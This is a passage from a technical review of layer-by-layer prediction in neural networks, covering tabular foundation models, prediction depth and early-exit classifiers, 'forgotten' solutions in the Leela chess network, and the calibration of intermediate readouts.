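| Feature engineering and labelling | separates the classes and builds up labels for the query rows | the decoders improve rapidly |
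| Prediction ensembling | combines the internal labels and converts them into a form the head can read | the decoders have levelled off, but the head keeps improving |
| Prediction calibration | adjusts the prediction for the original head | both rank well, but balanced accuracy jumps and entropy keeps changing |

The stages can overlap, and not every model shows all of them. Latent mapping is weak in TabICL and LimiX-2M, whose encoders do more of the preparation. Prediction ensembling is clear only in TabPFN 2 and 2.5.

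The evidence does not justify describing the third stage as "ensembling". The curves show that the head catches up with the decoders, but a change of basis like the one in the jet classifier would have the same effect. Justifying the term would require finding separate predictions in different parts of the network and showing that later layers combine them.

Classes also continue to separate after the second stage. In all six models, the distance between rows of different classes generally grew relative to the distance between rows of the same class, up to the later layers. Gong and colleagues compared each query row in TabPFN-3 with the average support row of every class, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The difference in similarity between the closest class and the second closest rose from 0.055 after the first layer to 0.147 after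 the 21st, and to 0.247 over the last three layers. Late layers therefore change the geometry of the classes as well as the output probabilities.

### Skipping and reordering layers

The stages were inferred from the curves, so the curves can't also confirm them. Removing layers provides a separate test. If the first stage prepares the input for all the later layers, skipping an early layer should harm the predictions most.

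Balef and colleagues found this in all the models except TabICL and LimiX-2M. Biloš and colleagues found the same division in newer models. In the first version of Mitra, another tabular foundation model, removing the first block lowered accuracy by 15.8 percentage points, while removing any other block lowered it by no more than 2. In TabICLv2, disabling the last block of the column encoder lowered accuracy by 28 points, while disabling any single main layer lowered it by less than 3. These results are good evidence for an early preparatory stage, which can take place in the encoder or the first main layer.

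Skipping a middle or late layer barely changed the ROC-AUC of the six models. This is weak evidence about the calibration stage because ROC-AUC ignores the decision threshold, so a layer could look dispensable even if it were essential for balanced accuracy. The entropy measurements are more informative and show that the final layers of TabPFN 2.5 are largely responsible for its confidence. In regression, skipping the last layer of the TabPFN models reduced performance, perhaps because their regression head must distinguish up to 5,000 ranges of values.

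Layers may be necessary as a group even when each one is dispensable on its own. When Biloš and colleagues made attention uniform in all 12 main layers of TabICLv2, accuracy fell by 29 points. Cannistraci and Vogt, in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced up to about 94% of a model's blocks with a linear map and preserved its performance. The two results are compatible because a linear map can still convert early states into a format that the remaining blocks can use. This conversion may be much of what the replaced blocks contribute to the prediction.

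The order of the layers matters too. Swapping neighbouring layers generally worsened the six models' predictions, especially those of version 2 of TabPFN. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the layers of TabPFN-3, its average accuracy on 60 tables fell from 80.6% to 65.0%. Reversing the layers reduced it to 68.2%. The layers must therefore be more specialised than the simplest form of the iterative inference hypothesis suggests, because their order would hardly matter if each made the same small refinement.

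### What counts as self-repair

A network might still perform well without a layer because the layer did little, or because later layers made up for its absence. Balef and colleagues call the second case self-repair. To look for it, they skipped one layer and applied the layer-specific decoders to every layer after it. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped immediately afterward and then recovered, most clearly in TabPFN version 2. Skipping the first layer usually caused a lasting drop. They take the recovery as a sign that several layers do overlapping work.

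One objection to this experiment is that a drop followed by a recovery doesn't show that later layers reacted to the missing layer. Suppose each of 12 layers adds 1 to the score of the correct class. Skipping the second layer leaves the score at 1 instead of 2 at that point, and at 11 instead of 12 at the end. Losing 1 point out of 2 could change some rankings, while losing 1 out of 12 would hardly affect the ROC-AUC. Performance would appear to recover even though the later layers behaved as usual.

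The reply proposes a stricter definition of self-repair, taken from research on language models, that compares two effects of removing a layer. The total effect is the change in the output when later layers can respond, and the direct effect is the change when their outputs are held at their normal values. Self-repair requires a large direct effect and a small total effect. If both are near zero, the layer was redundant. In an example of self-repair, one layer normally adds 2 to the correct class's score and the next adds 1. Removing the first has a direct effect of 2, but the second then adds 3 instead of 1, so the total effect is zero.

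The reply applied this test to LimiX-2M, Mitra, TabICL and TabFM on the same 15 TabArena tables, but replaced a layer's output with one from a different input instead of skipping the layer. Self-repair occurred in 11% of table-layer combinations in LimiX-2M and at most 2% in the other three models. Redundancy was much more common in those three, ranging from 41% in TabICL to 78% in TabFM.

The stricter definition is a better test of the claim that later layers compensate, because it measures their response directly. The reply weakens the general conclusion, but it doesn't rule out self-repair in TabPFN, where Balef and colleagues saw the clearest recovery, because it includes no tests of any version of that model. Whatever the mechanism, the recovery curves still show that a prediction can become usable again after the loss of a layer.

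### One layer used six times

If later layers mostly refine the same prediction, a network might need only one layer, applied repeatedly. Balef and colleagues tested this with nanoTabPFN, a small model similar to version 2 of TabPFN. They trained three networks for 10,000 steps on the same kind of synthetic tables: one with six different layers, one with a single layer, and one that applies a single layer up to six times.

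The looped network performed almost as well as the six-layer one with about 20% of the parameters (750,154 instead of 3,717,514). The network that used its single layer only once did clearly worse with the same number of parameters as the looped one, so the improvement came from the repeated computation. However, the looped network took 68.8 hours to train, about 10% longer than the six-layer one.

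The looped network's head could also read the state after each repetition, without separate decoders. The long delay before a head can read the hidden state is therefore avoidable. It may arise in ordinary models because training scores only the last layer's prediction.

These networks were small and performed worse than the best models, but *LoopICL* (Balef and Eggensperger, 2026) has since applied the idea at full scale. Its model repeats one block and performs about as well as TabICLv2, using the same amount of computation and nearly 90% fewer parameters. In a smaller comparison, the looped version did better than a version with six different blocks on 54 real tables but worse on synthetic ones. It was also harder to train.

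The looped models show that a network can learn to reuse one layer, and they support iterative refinement as a workable way to solve tabular tasks, but ordinary models don't necessarily work this way. When Gong and colleagues replaced the full sequence of blocks in the trained TabPFN-3 with one of its blocks repeated, accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 points over ten tables. It fell by 31.2 points on a table of vehicle types, though on a diabetes table the repeated block did slightly better than the full model. Together with the shuffling experiments, these results show that the layers of TabPFN-3 play different roles.

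### Networks trained on a single table

Most neural networks for tables learn one task from one dataset, and there is little layer-by-layer evidence about them. A paper on TabTransformer in the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Weakly Supervised Learning (WeaSuL)* (2021) fitted linear models to the hidden states of different layers, in an early probe of such a network. The full network did better than a version without transformer layers on 14 of 15 datasets, but the average gain in the area under the curve was only 1.0%, which leaves little room for predictions to improve with depth.

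Gong and colleagues trained an eight-layer FT-Transformer, another design for single datasets, to compare with TabPFN-3. They counted how many directions describe most of the variation among each model's hidden states. The number rose sharply and later fell in TabPFN-3, but mostly fell in the FT-Transformer. The comparison covers only the geometry of the hidden states, and the accuracy of early predictions could change differently.

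The depths reported for foundation models may not apply to networks trained on a single table. Such a network stores the relationship between features and classes in its weights, so it doesn't have to infer it from support rows during the forward pass. Its predictions might therefore become usable at earlier layers, but testing this would require the same comparison between its original head and readers trained for each layer.

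## Inputs that settle early, inputs that settle late and correct answers that are lost

Accuracy can rise from 60% to 70% between two layers because 10% of the inputs become correct, or because 25% become correct and 15% become wrong. The average accuracy curve is the same in both cases, so researchers have to follow individual inputs through the network to tell them apart. The early work used image classifiers, and the most detailed study so far used a chess network.

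### A steady average

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed linear probes along a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, averaging each channel over the spatial grid. The probes' error fell from 99% on the input to 94% after the first residual block and 31% after the 16th. It rose only once, from 76% to 77%, where the number of channels doubles. Alain and Bengio found this nearly uninterrupted decline surprising because training optimizes only the final output.

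Later probes also had more numbers as input, 2,048 instead of 256. But error fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so the extra numbers can't explain the whole trend. A probe can improve with depth even when the network has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

The trend doesn't always continue to the last layer. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) fitted non-linear readers to a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy usually peaked one or two layers below the top, perhaps because the top layers had become too specialised to the original training objective.

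### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early the network settles on its answer for a single image. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network and store their hidden states at a series of points, from the input to the final probabilities.
2. At each point, find the 30 training images whose hidden states are closest to that of the image under study, and take the most common label among them as the reading.
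3. Find the earliest point from which every reading agrees with the network's final answer. This point is the prediction depth.

Prediction depth therefore corresponds to the saturation layer in vision transformers, except that a vote among neighbours gives the prediction at each layer. The vote works on layers of any width and needs no training, so it suits convolutional networks.

Baldock and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and a plain network with seven hidden layers on four image sets. Average prediction depth increased from pictures of clothing to house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which matches how hard the tasks seem. The networks tended to agree on which images settle late. The two convolutional networks agreed more with each other than with the plain one, so prediction depth depends partly on the network's design.

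### Accuracy, margins and wrong labels

Unseen images that settled early were more likely to be classified correctly. To find out why, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random 90% portions of the training images and compared their answers for the images left out. Nearly all the networks agreed on images that settled early, but the answer for images that settled late often depended on the random starting weights and the choice of training images.

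Early settling therefore indicates a consistent answer, which is usually but not always correct. For example, some photographs of birds in flight against a blue sky settled early as "airplane" in many networks.

Prediction depth is also related to the output margin, the difference between the two highest logits. Across CIFAR-10 test images, the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the margin was −0.70. The correlation was almost the same (−0.69) for the input margin, an estimate of how small a change to the image could alter the predicted class. Images whose predictions settle late thus tend to lie near a boundary between classes. When Baldock and colleagues trained a network in a way that doesn't encourage large margins, its hidden states grouped the images by class only in the last layers. However, they changed both the loss and the optimisation method, so the small margins may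 not be the cause of the late grouping.

In another experiment, 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones. In early layers, the vote among neighbours tended to put mislabelled images in their original class, while in later layers it moved towards the random label. This is because a mislabelled cat initially lies near other cats, most of which still have the right label. Its neighbours can give it the random label only if it moves near images that share that label, which requires memorising the training set. The same sequence occurred during training, when the network first put these images in their original class and later learned the random labels.

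An image can have one depth when it is in the training set and another when the network has never seen it. Combining the two gives four extreme types, which Baldock and colleagues illustrated with birds:

| | Settles early as a training image | Settles late as a training image |
|---|---|---|
| **Settles early when unseen** | typical members of the class, such as small garden birds | images that look like another class, such as birds against a blue sky |
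| **Settles late when unseen** | images that are ambiguous without the label, such as ostriches | unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

For the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fitted the lower-left type, the full network was 25% accurate, while the vote among neighbours at layer 4 was 98% accurate. But finding these images required their correct labels, because an image's depth when it is in the training set depends on its label. The curves that suggested using a middle layer came from the same 100 images. The result shows that a correct early reading can disappear, but it doesn't provide a way to improve predictions for new photographs.

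### Later evidence on prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues expected the pattern to hold outside image classification. Gong and colleagues found something similar in tabular foundation models. They defined the difficulty of a table from the model's final accuracy a and the number of classes C:

$$D = 1 - \frac{a - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

Perfect accuracy gives a difficulty of 0 and chance gives 1, so 80% accuracy on two classes gives 0.4. Predictions settled later on average for harder tables. Within tables, the group divided each row's distance to the nearest row of another class by its distance to the nearest row of its own class. A ratio below 1 means the closest row belongs to a different class. The median ratio was 1.52 for rows whose predictions settled early and stayed stable, and 0.81 for those whose predictions switched most. The ratio comes from the original table rather than from hidden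 states, so it is independent evidence that predictions for ambiguous inputs take longer to settle.

Other recent work treats prediction depth as only one aspect of difficulty. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure difficulty for the model, and measures difficulty in the data and disagreement among human annotators separately. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages it with several other scores, because a single score may not distinguish difficulty from membership of a particular subgroup of the data. The paper also describes prediction depth as the earliest layer at which an image can be classified correctly, which is a different quantity.

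### Correct midway, wrong at the end

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) looked directly for correct answers that disappear. They attached six internal classifiers to each of four convolutional networks, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation. Each classifier shrinks the grid to at most 4×4 positions and applies one linear layer. In the experiments described here, the original weights stayed frozen, so the network's own answers didn't change.

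Kaya and colleagues call it overthinking when an internal classifier is right before the end. Overthinking wastes computation if the final answer is also right, and it is destructive if the final answer is wrong. Their main example is VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The percentages below are shares of all test images:

| Classifier | First correct at this point | First correct at this point but wrong at the end |
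|---|---|---|
| 15% of the computation | 24% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 6% | 2% |
| 75% | 8% | 3% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Final output | 4% | – |
| Never correct | 25% | – |

The network's own accuracy was 59%, but at least one classifier was right for 75% of the images. The difference of 16 percentage points is about two fifths of the network's errors. That share reached about half in other cases. On CIFAR-10, where the networks misclassified only 6% to 9% of images, the difference was 4 percentage points.

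Kaya and colleagues suggest that early classifiers recognise the most prominent object and later layers pick up misleading details. In one example, the first classifier's answer, "banana", depended on the overall shape, while the final answer, "ice cream", depended on the exposed tip of the fruit. This explanation may be true of some images, but the totals don't establish it.

### Why counting any correct layer inflates the result

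An image counts towards the 75% if any of seven answers is right. Adding another classifier can raise this figure but never lower it, even if the classifier guesses at random. If n independent guesses are each right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct guess is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Fifteen independent guesses will include at least one correct answer about 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79), even though each guess is right only 10% of the time.

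By the same formula, six independent guesses that are each right about 8% of the time would produce the share of early hits (39%) observed among the images VGG-16 finally gets wrong. An 8% success rate is far better than chance with 200 classes, but it is about what guessing among a dozen similar classes would give. Real layers are not independent, because each builds on the one before. Their mistakes overlap, so they produce fewer lucky hits than this calculation suggests, and the true contribution of luck is unknown.

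In the same experiment, little of the gain was available without knowing the correct answer. The best single internal classifier was 59.3% accurate, compared with 58.6% for the network, and a rule that chose among the classifiers by their confidence reached 60.4%. Correct answers that later disappeared had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers, which is consistent with many of the lost answers being near-guesses.

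*Zero Time Waste* (2021) found that discarding early answers loses useful information, and its method of combining the outputs of successive classifiers outperformed other early-exit methods on several datasets. This is better evidence that early answers are useful than a count of the inputs that at least one layer gets right, because the method has to combine the outputs without knowing the correct label.

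Kaya and colleagues found a clear case of lost answers in a version of VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker adds in training. Whenever a small white square appeared in a corner of a CIFAR-10 image, the network labeled the image "dog". On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was 87% accurate, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final output 12%. The fourth classifier alone was right most of the time, so luck can't explain the result. But the backdoor was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often networks lose correct answers without one.

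### A chess network, layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues have studied lost answers in the most detail, in Leela's policy network. They read its move probabilities at each layer with the post-norm version of the logit lens, then ran chess games between the layers, always choosing the most probable move. They report the results as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

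| Moves read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding | 351 |
| Layer 1 | 609 |
| Layer 6 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1117 |
| Layer 13 | 1356 |
| Layer 14 | 1670 |
| Layer 15 (full network) | 2268 |

Every layer played better than the one before, but more than two thirds of the improvement after layer 1 came from the last three layers. The same readings also played other programs on Lichess, a public chess site, and their ratings there followed a similar pattern.

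Prediction entropy did not reflect this progress. Its median over 10,000 positions from computer games stayed nearly constant from layer to layer, while the ranking of the moves changed almost completely. The rank correlation between a layer's ranking and the final one was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 13. The network reorders the moves across layers instead of gradually concentrating probability on one of them.

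One puzzle shows how much the most probable move can change between layers. The solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate, and the full network gives it a probability of 87.5%. Seven moves ranked first at some point over the 15 layers. The sacrifice ranked first after layers 7 to 9, fell behind a queen check, regained first place, lost it to a rook move after layer 13, and regained it after layer 14.

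### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some intermediate layer ranks the correct move first and the full network doesn't. In one example, the correct move is a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the next move. Its probability was 57.0% after layer 14 but only 36.0% in the final output, just below a pawn move at 36.1%.

To collect many such cases, the group searched about 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept those that were hard for a weaker network and in which the opponent's reply was nearly forced. They also required the full network to give every later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Similar criteria yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

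The forgotten puzzles have much in common. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the first move is a check in 76.9%. In 68.3%, the network's preferred move is a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They tested this with the evaluation terms of an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which assigns numbers to concepts such as king safety. If $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move m at layer ℓ and $\Delta c_m$ is the change that m makes to concept c, the layer's preference for the concept is

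$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

For example, if one move has a probability of 0.6 and raises king safety by 20 points, and another has a probability of 0.4 and lowers it by 10, the preference for king safety is 8 (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10). In the late layers, the preference for the player's own king safety rose and the preference for creating threats fell.

The group then shifted the hidden states of all 64 squares after layer 14 in the direction that most reduces the network's tendency to limit the opponent's threats. The shift was half as long as an average hidden state. It recovered the solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The group had chosen the setting on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

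### Did the network "know" the solution?

The any-layer count is not evidence that the network computed the correct answer and then overrode it. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, seven different moves each ranked first at one layer or another, and any of them would have counted as found if it had been the solution. Sandmann and colleagues saw a gap between "solved by some layer" and "solved by this layer" in several other Leela networks, but some gap is almost inevitable when the top-ranked move changes this often between layers.

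Reading one fixed layer removes the counting problem. A reading from layer 14 gives the correct move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and one from halfway through layer 15, after its attention step, does so in 63.4%. But the researchers selected these puzzles because the final output fails on them, so almost any other competent readout would do better. On the solved puzzles, layer 14 is right only 76.7% of the time. Over both sets together, layer 14 gives the correct move in 68% of puzzles and the full network in 73%, so the last layer improves accuracy overall.

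Stronger evidence has to show how the network arrived at the correct move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela only on puzzles it solves. They looked for signs that it represents the third move of the line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

They mainly used activation patching, which replaces the hidden state of one square with the state from a slightly altered board. At layer 10 in their numbering, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among ordinary squares averaged 0.55. Sandmann and colleagues found the same pattern in forgotten puzzles, with smaller effects. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had a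 larger effect than 95% of the patches to random squares.

Patching thus shows that the probability remaining on the correct move depends on information about a later move. But the test measures the final output, so it doesn't show that this information ranked the correct move first at an earlier layer.

Sandmann and colleagues ran another test of that point, using an attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found to pass information from the third move's square to the first move's square. They cut this one connection and checked whether the correct move lost first place after layer 14. They also cut it together with a similar connection in another head. As a control, they cut the strongest other connection in each head.

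| Puzzles with the correct move first after layer 14 | Connections cut | Correct move loses first place | Same, in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,068 in which patching detected look-ahead | one | 29.9% | 5.8% |
| The same 2,068 | two | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| All 3,781 | two | 32.2% | 8.4% |

This is the best answer to the objection that the early solutions were lucky guesses. If they were, cutting a connection that carries information about a future move should do no more harm than cutting another one. However, the evidence covers only the roughly 1,220 puzzles in the last row, or 14% of the forgotten set, and some of those would have changed in the control too. There is no such test for the puzzles in which only some other layer preferred the correct move.

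The real share could be higher, because information about future moves can also travel by other routes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the first of these two heads matters most in puzzles where the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to.

Probes provide weaker support. They identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. But the researchers started each probe from the square of the correct first move, a move the network had failed to choose. Cruz notes that a probe can also find information the network doesn't use to choose its move. Similarly, requiring the network to play the later moves well shows only that it can continue the line once the first move has been played.

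Steering the network away from safe play can change its output, which supports the claim that a preference for safe play helps to suppress the solution, but it doesn't show that the network had worked out the solution beforehand. In the collection of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply totals of about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 never-solved ones, so nearly half of the newly solved puzzles had no earlier solution to recover. Steering also made the network fail on 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

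Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices and checks, so a push towards risky moves should help with puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their steering merely favoured these types of move. Concepts that distinguish these types better did tend to steer better, but reducing the weight on the opponent's threats worked better than this relationship predicts. Steering in random directions helped much less. The preference for safety is therefore a plausible cause, though the group hasn't identified how the network implements it.

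The group also checked whether the final answer was an error by the standard of Leela's own training, which teaches the policy network to match the results of a search through possible continuations. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them. Training would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but this result doesn't show whether the network had found it.

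An earlier layer of Leela may have ranked the correct move first without having computed that it wins. Leela's value head estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from the same final hidden states. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, but it rates each position with the move already played. In the original position, its average win probability is only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, the estimate is 8.3% before the sacrifice and 99.3% after it. If an earlier layer had computed that checkmate was forced, that result didn't reach the value head.

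## What confidence at an early layer does and does not tell

Every early reading includes class probabilities, and the highest of them is the reading's confidence. If the head gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 halfway through a network, that doesn't guarantee any of three separate claims: that the photograph probably shows a cat, that the final layer will also predict "cat", or that the hidden state already separates cats clearly from other animals.

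### Correctness, agreement and separation

Testing whether confidence predicts correctness requires labelled inputs. For example, about 90% of predictions with a confidence of about 0.9 should be right. Testing whether confidence predicts agreement with the network's final answers requires only those answers, without labels. Testing class separation requires a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the scores, such as two-class ROC-AUC.

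Suppose a middle layer classifies 100 photographs, each with a confidence of about 0.8. The final layer agrees with 92 of these predictions, but only 70 of the 100 are correct. The confidence therefore overstates how often the middle layer is correct and understates how often it agrees with the final layer. The gap between agreement and accuracy can be large in a network that makes many errors. The VGG-16 that Kaya and colleagues tested on Tiny ImageNet was 59% accurate, so an early layer that always agreed with the network's final output would be wrong 41% of the time.

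Confidence can also be low when the classes are well separated. At the last particle layer of the jet classifier, the average scores corresponded to probabilities of about 0.5, although a linear probe separated the jets well. In the chess network, entropy hardly changed while play improved.

The way a readout is trained determines what its probabilities at an early layer can be expected to predict. Probes and layer-specific decoders are trained on correct labels, so their probabilities estimate the chance of being right. The tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final layer's probabilities, including any overconfidence in them. The logit lens has no training at the layer it reads, so there is no particular reason to expect its probabilities to match either the chance of being right or the final layer's probabilities.

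### Calibration error and log loss

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far confidence departs from the share of correct predictions. It sorts predictions into m bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\big|$$

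Here $n_j$ is the number of predictions in bin j and n is the total.

Layer A, from the earlier example with four inputs, is badly calibrated. Its scores were 3.1 and 2.6 for the positives and 2.0 and 1.4 for the negatives, which give positive-class probabilities of 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.80. Its mean confidence is 89%, but its accuracy is 50%. With bins of width 0.1, the two positives fall in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 100%, and the two negatives fall in another, with a mean confidence of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0%. The ECE is ½ × 0.06 + ½ × 0.84 = 0.45. With a single bin it would be 0.39, so ECE values are comparable only if they use the same bins.

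A low ECE doesn't show that a layer has useful information. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that if two classes are the same size, a reading that gives each a probability of 0.5 for every input is calibrated. A nearly perfect classifier can be calibrated too, so two layers with the same ECE may differ greatly in how well they distinguish the classes.

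Log loss takes both qualities into account. It is the average penalty for the probability that each input's correct class receives:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

The log loss is 0.69 when the correct class gets a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gets 0.01. Layer A has a log loss of 0.97, which is worse than that of a reading that always gives 0.5.

With three or more classes, log loss also detects errors that ECE misses, because ECE measures only the top class. Suppose a network always predicts with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero however it divides the remaining 0.3 among the other classes. But when one of those classes is correct, the log loss for that example is 1.9 if the network gave the class a probability of 0.15, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001. Kubaty and colleagues use this to prove that a network with perfectly calibrated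 confidence can have an arbitrarily high log loss.

### Lowering the confidence or moving the threshold

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended as the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides all the logits z by one positive number T, the temperature:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. Researchers choose the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples outside the training set. For the four inputs at layer A, a value of 5 is close to the best:

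| Change at layer A | Scores of the positives | Scores of the negatives | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1, 2.6 | 2.0, 1.4 | 89% | 50% | 0.97 |
| Divide by 5 | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.40, 0.28 | 61% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Subtract 2.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | −0.3, −0.9 | 64% | 100% | 0.46 |

Temperature scaling lowers the confidence but corrects none of the predictions, because dividing a score by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Subtracting 2.3 from each score, which is the same as moving the threshold from 0 to 2.3, makes all four predictions correct. The reading is then underconfident, with a mean confidence of 64% and an accuracy of 100%, so a good threshold doesn't ensure calibration.

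The same limit applies to the middle layers of tabular models, which already rank rows well but don't yet classify them well. Temperature scaling could make their probabilities better calibrated on average, but it would leave misclassified rows on the wrong side of the threshold.

Kubaty and colleagues show that, with more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. Recalibrating a layer can therefore change which of its predictions seem most reliable.

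### Where miscalibrated early readings come from

Without normalisation, confidence can rise with depth just because the hidden state gets larger. Normalisation removes this effect but can amplify weak signals. Suppose the toy network with the classes cat, dog and ship has an early hidden state of (0.02, 0.01, −0.03). Applied directly to this state, the head gives logits of 0.05, 0 and −0.01, and "cat" has a probability of 0.35, barely above chance. Layer normalisation first divides the state by its standard deviation, about 0.02, giving (0.93, 0.46, −1.39). The head then gives "cat" a probability of 0.86. A state 100 times larger would give the same result. "Cat" would get this high probability even if the small differences between the three numbers were noise.

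The final head was also trained on last-layer hidden states, and early states can point in quite different directions. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between each block's input and output. In a standard vision transformer, it was 0.63 for the first block (an angle of about 51°) and 0.82 for the fourth (about 35°). In DINOv2, it was already 0.94 for the first block. These figures compare neighbouring layers, not early layers with the head, but several turns of this size could cause the head to misread an early state. Training does not penalise the head for being confident in such cases.

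Training a separate head for each layer removes this mismatch but can itself cause overconfidence. Even after a head classifies all its training examples correctly, larger weights still reduce the training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1. Confidence then also rises on new inputs, though accuracy may not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that calibration can get worse even as classification error falls.

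### Calibration at different depths

Much of the evidence on trained heads comes from networks with built-in intermediate classifiers, or exits. In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) studied MSDNet, a convolutional network that learns all its exits together and can return an answer from any of them. The small, medium and large versions they trained all had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.18 and 0.19 on CIFAR-100.

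Their other results support overfitting as a cause. On ImageNet, with about 1.2 million training images, the ECE was 0.02 to 0.05. Networks of the same design had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.18 on Caltech-256, with about 23,000 training images in 257 categories. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training set size, because the tasks differ and the Caltech networks made twice as many passes through their training data. Each figure also averages over a range of computing budgets and mixes answers from several exits, so it doesn't show which depth is worst calibrated.

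*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) measured each exit of a large MSDNet separately. *ADC-RANet* (Severino de Araujo, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) published figures for RANet, whose early exits use a low-resolution version of the image. Both studies used CIFAR-100 and eight exits. In the RANet columns on stopping, an image stops at the first exit with a confidence of at least 80%, or at the last exit if no exit reaches 80%. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy.

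| Exit | MSDNet: ECE | RANet: accuracy on all images | RANet: images that stop here | RANet: accuracy on those images | RANet: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.062 | 67.4% | 58.0% | 87.7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 69.7% | 17.1% | 65.6% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 72.1% | 9.4% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.091 | 72.6% | 4.2% | 47.2% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 73.1% | 3.0% | 45.7% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 72.9% | 1.7% | 43.9% | 0.45 |
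| 7 | 0.119 | 73.9% | 1.4% | 44.8% | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.139 | 74.3% | 5.3% | 26.7% | 0.40 |

In MSDNet, calibration is best at the first exit and worst at the last. Early confidence can therefore be more reliable than late confidence, at least when every exit has its own trained classifier. The later exits may overfit more because they have more layers to fit the training images with. Little can be inferred from this result about the logit lens, whose head is not trained on early layers.

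The average can also hide serious errors at early exits. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer misclassified a simple photograph of a snake in its early layers. The fifth layer was the first with a confidence above 0.75, and its answer was wrong. This is only one image, but it shows that an early layer can be confidently wrong about an easy input.

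RANet's overconfidence figures must describe only the images that stop at each exit, which may be why RANet seems far worse calibrated than MSDNet. Across all test images, the fifth exit is 73.1% accurate, so its mean confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.27, but the table gives 0.48. By the fifth exit, the easy images have already stopped. The images that stop there are difficult ones with high-confidence predictions, many of which are wrong.

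Calibration at a given depth therefore depends on which inputs one includes. *CalexNet* (2025) describes a related mismatch in training. Heads added to a frozen network learn from all the training images, but in use they receive only the images that earlier exits have passed on. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which each of L exits is wrong on a share α of inputs, no two exits are wrong on the same input, and taking the first definite answer gives an error rate of Lα. With eight exits and an error rate of 5% at each, the combined rate would be 40%.

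### New kinds of images

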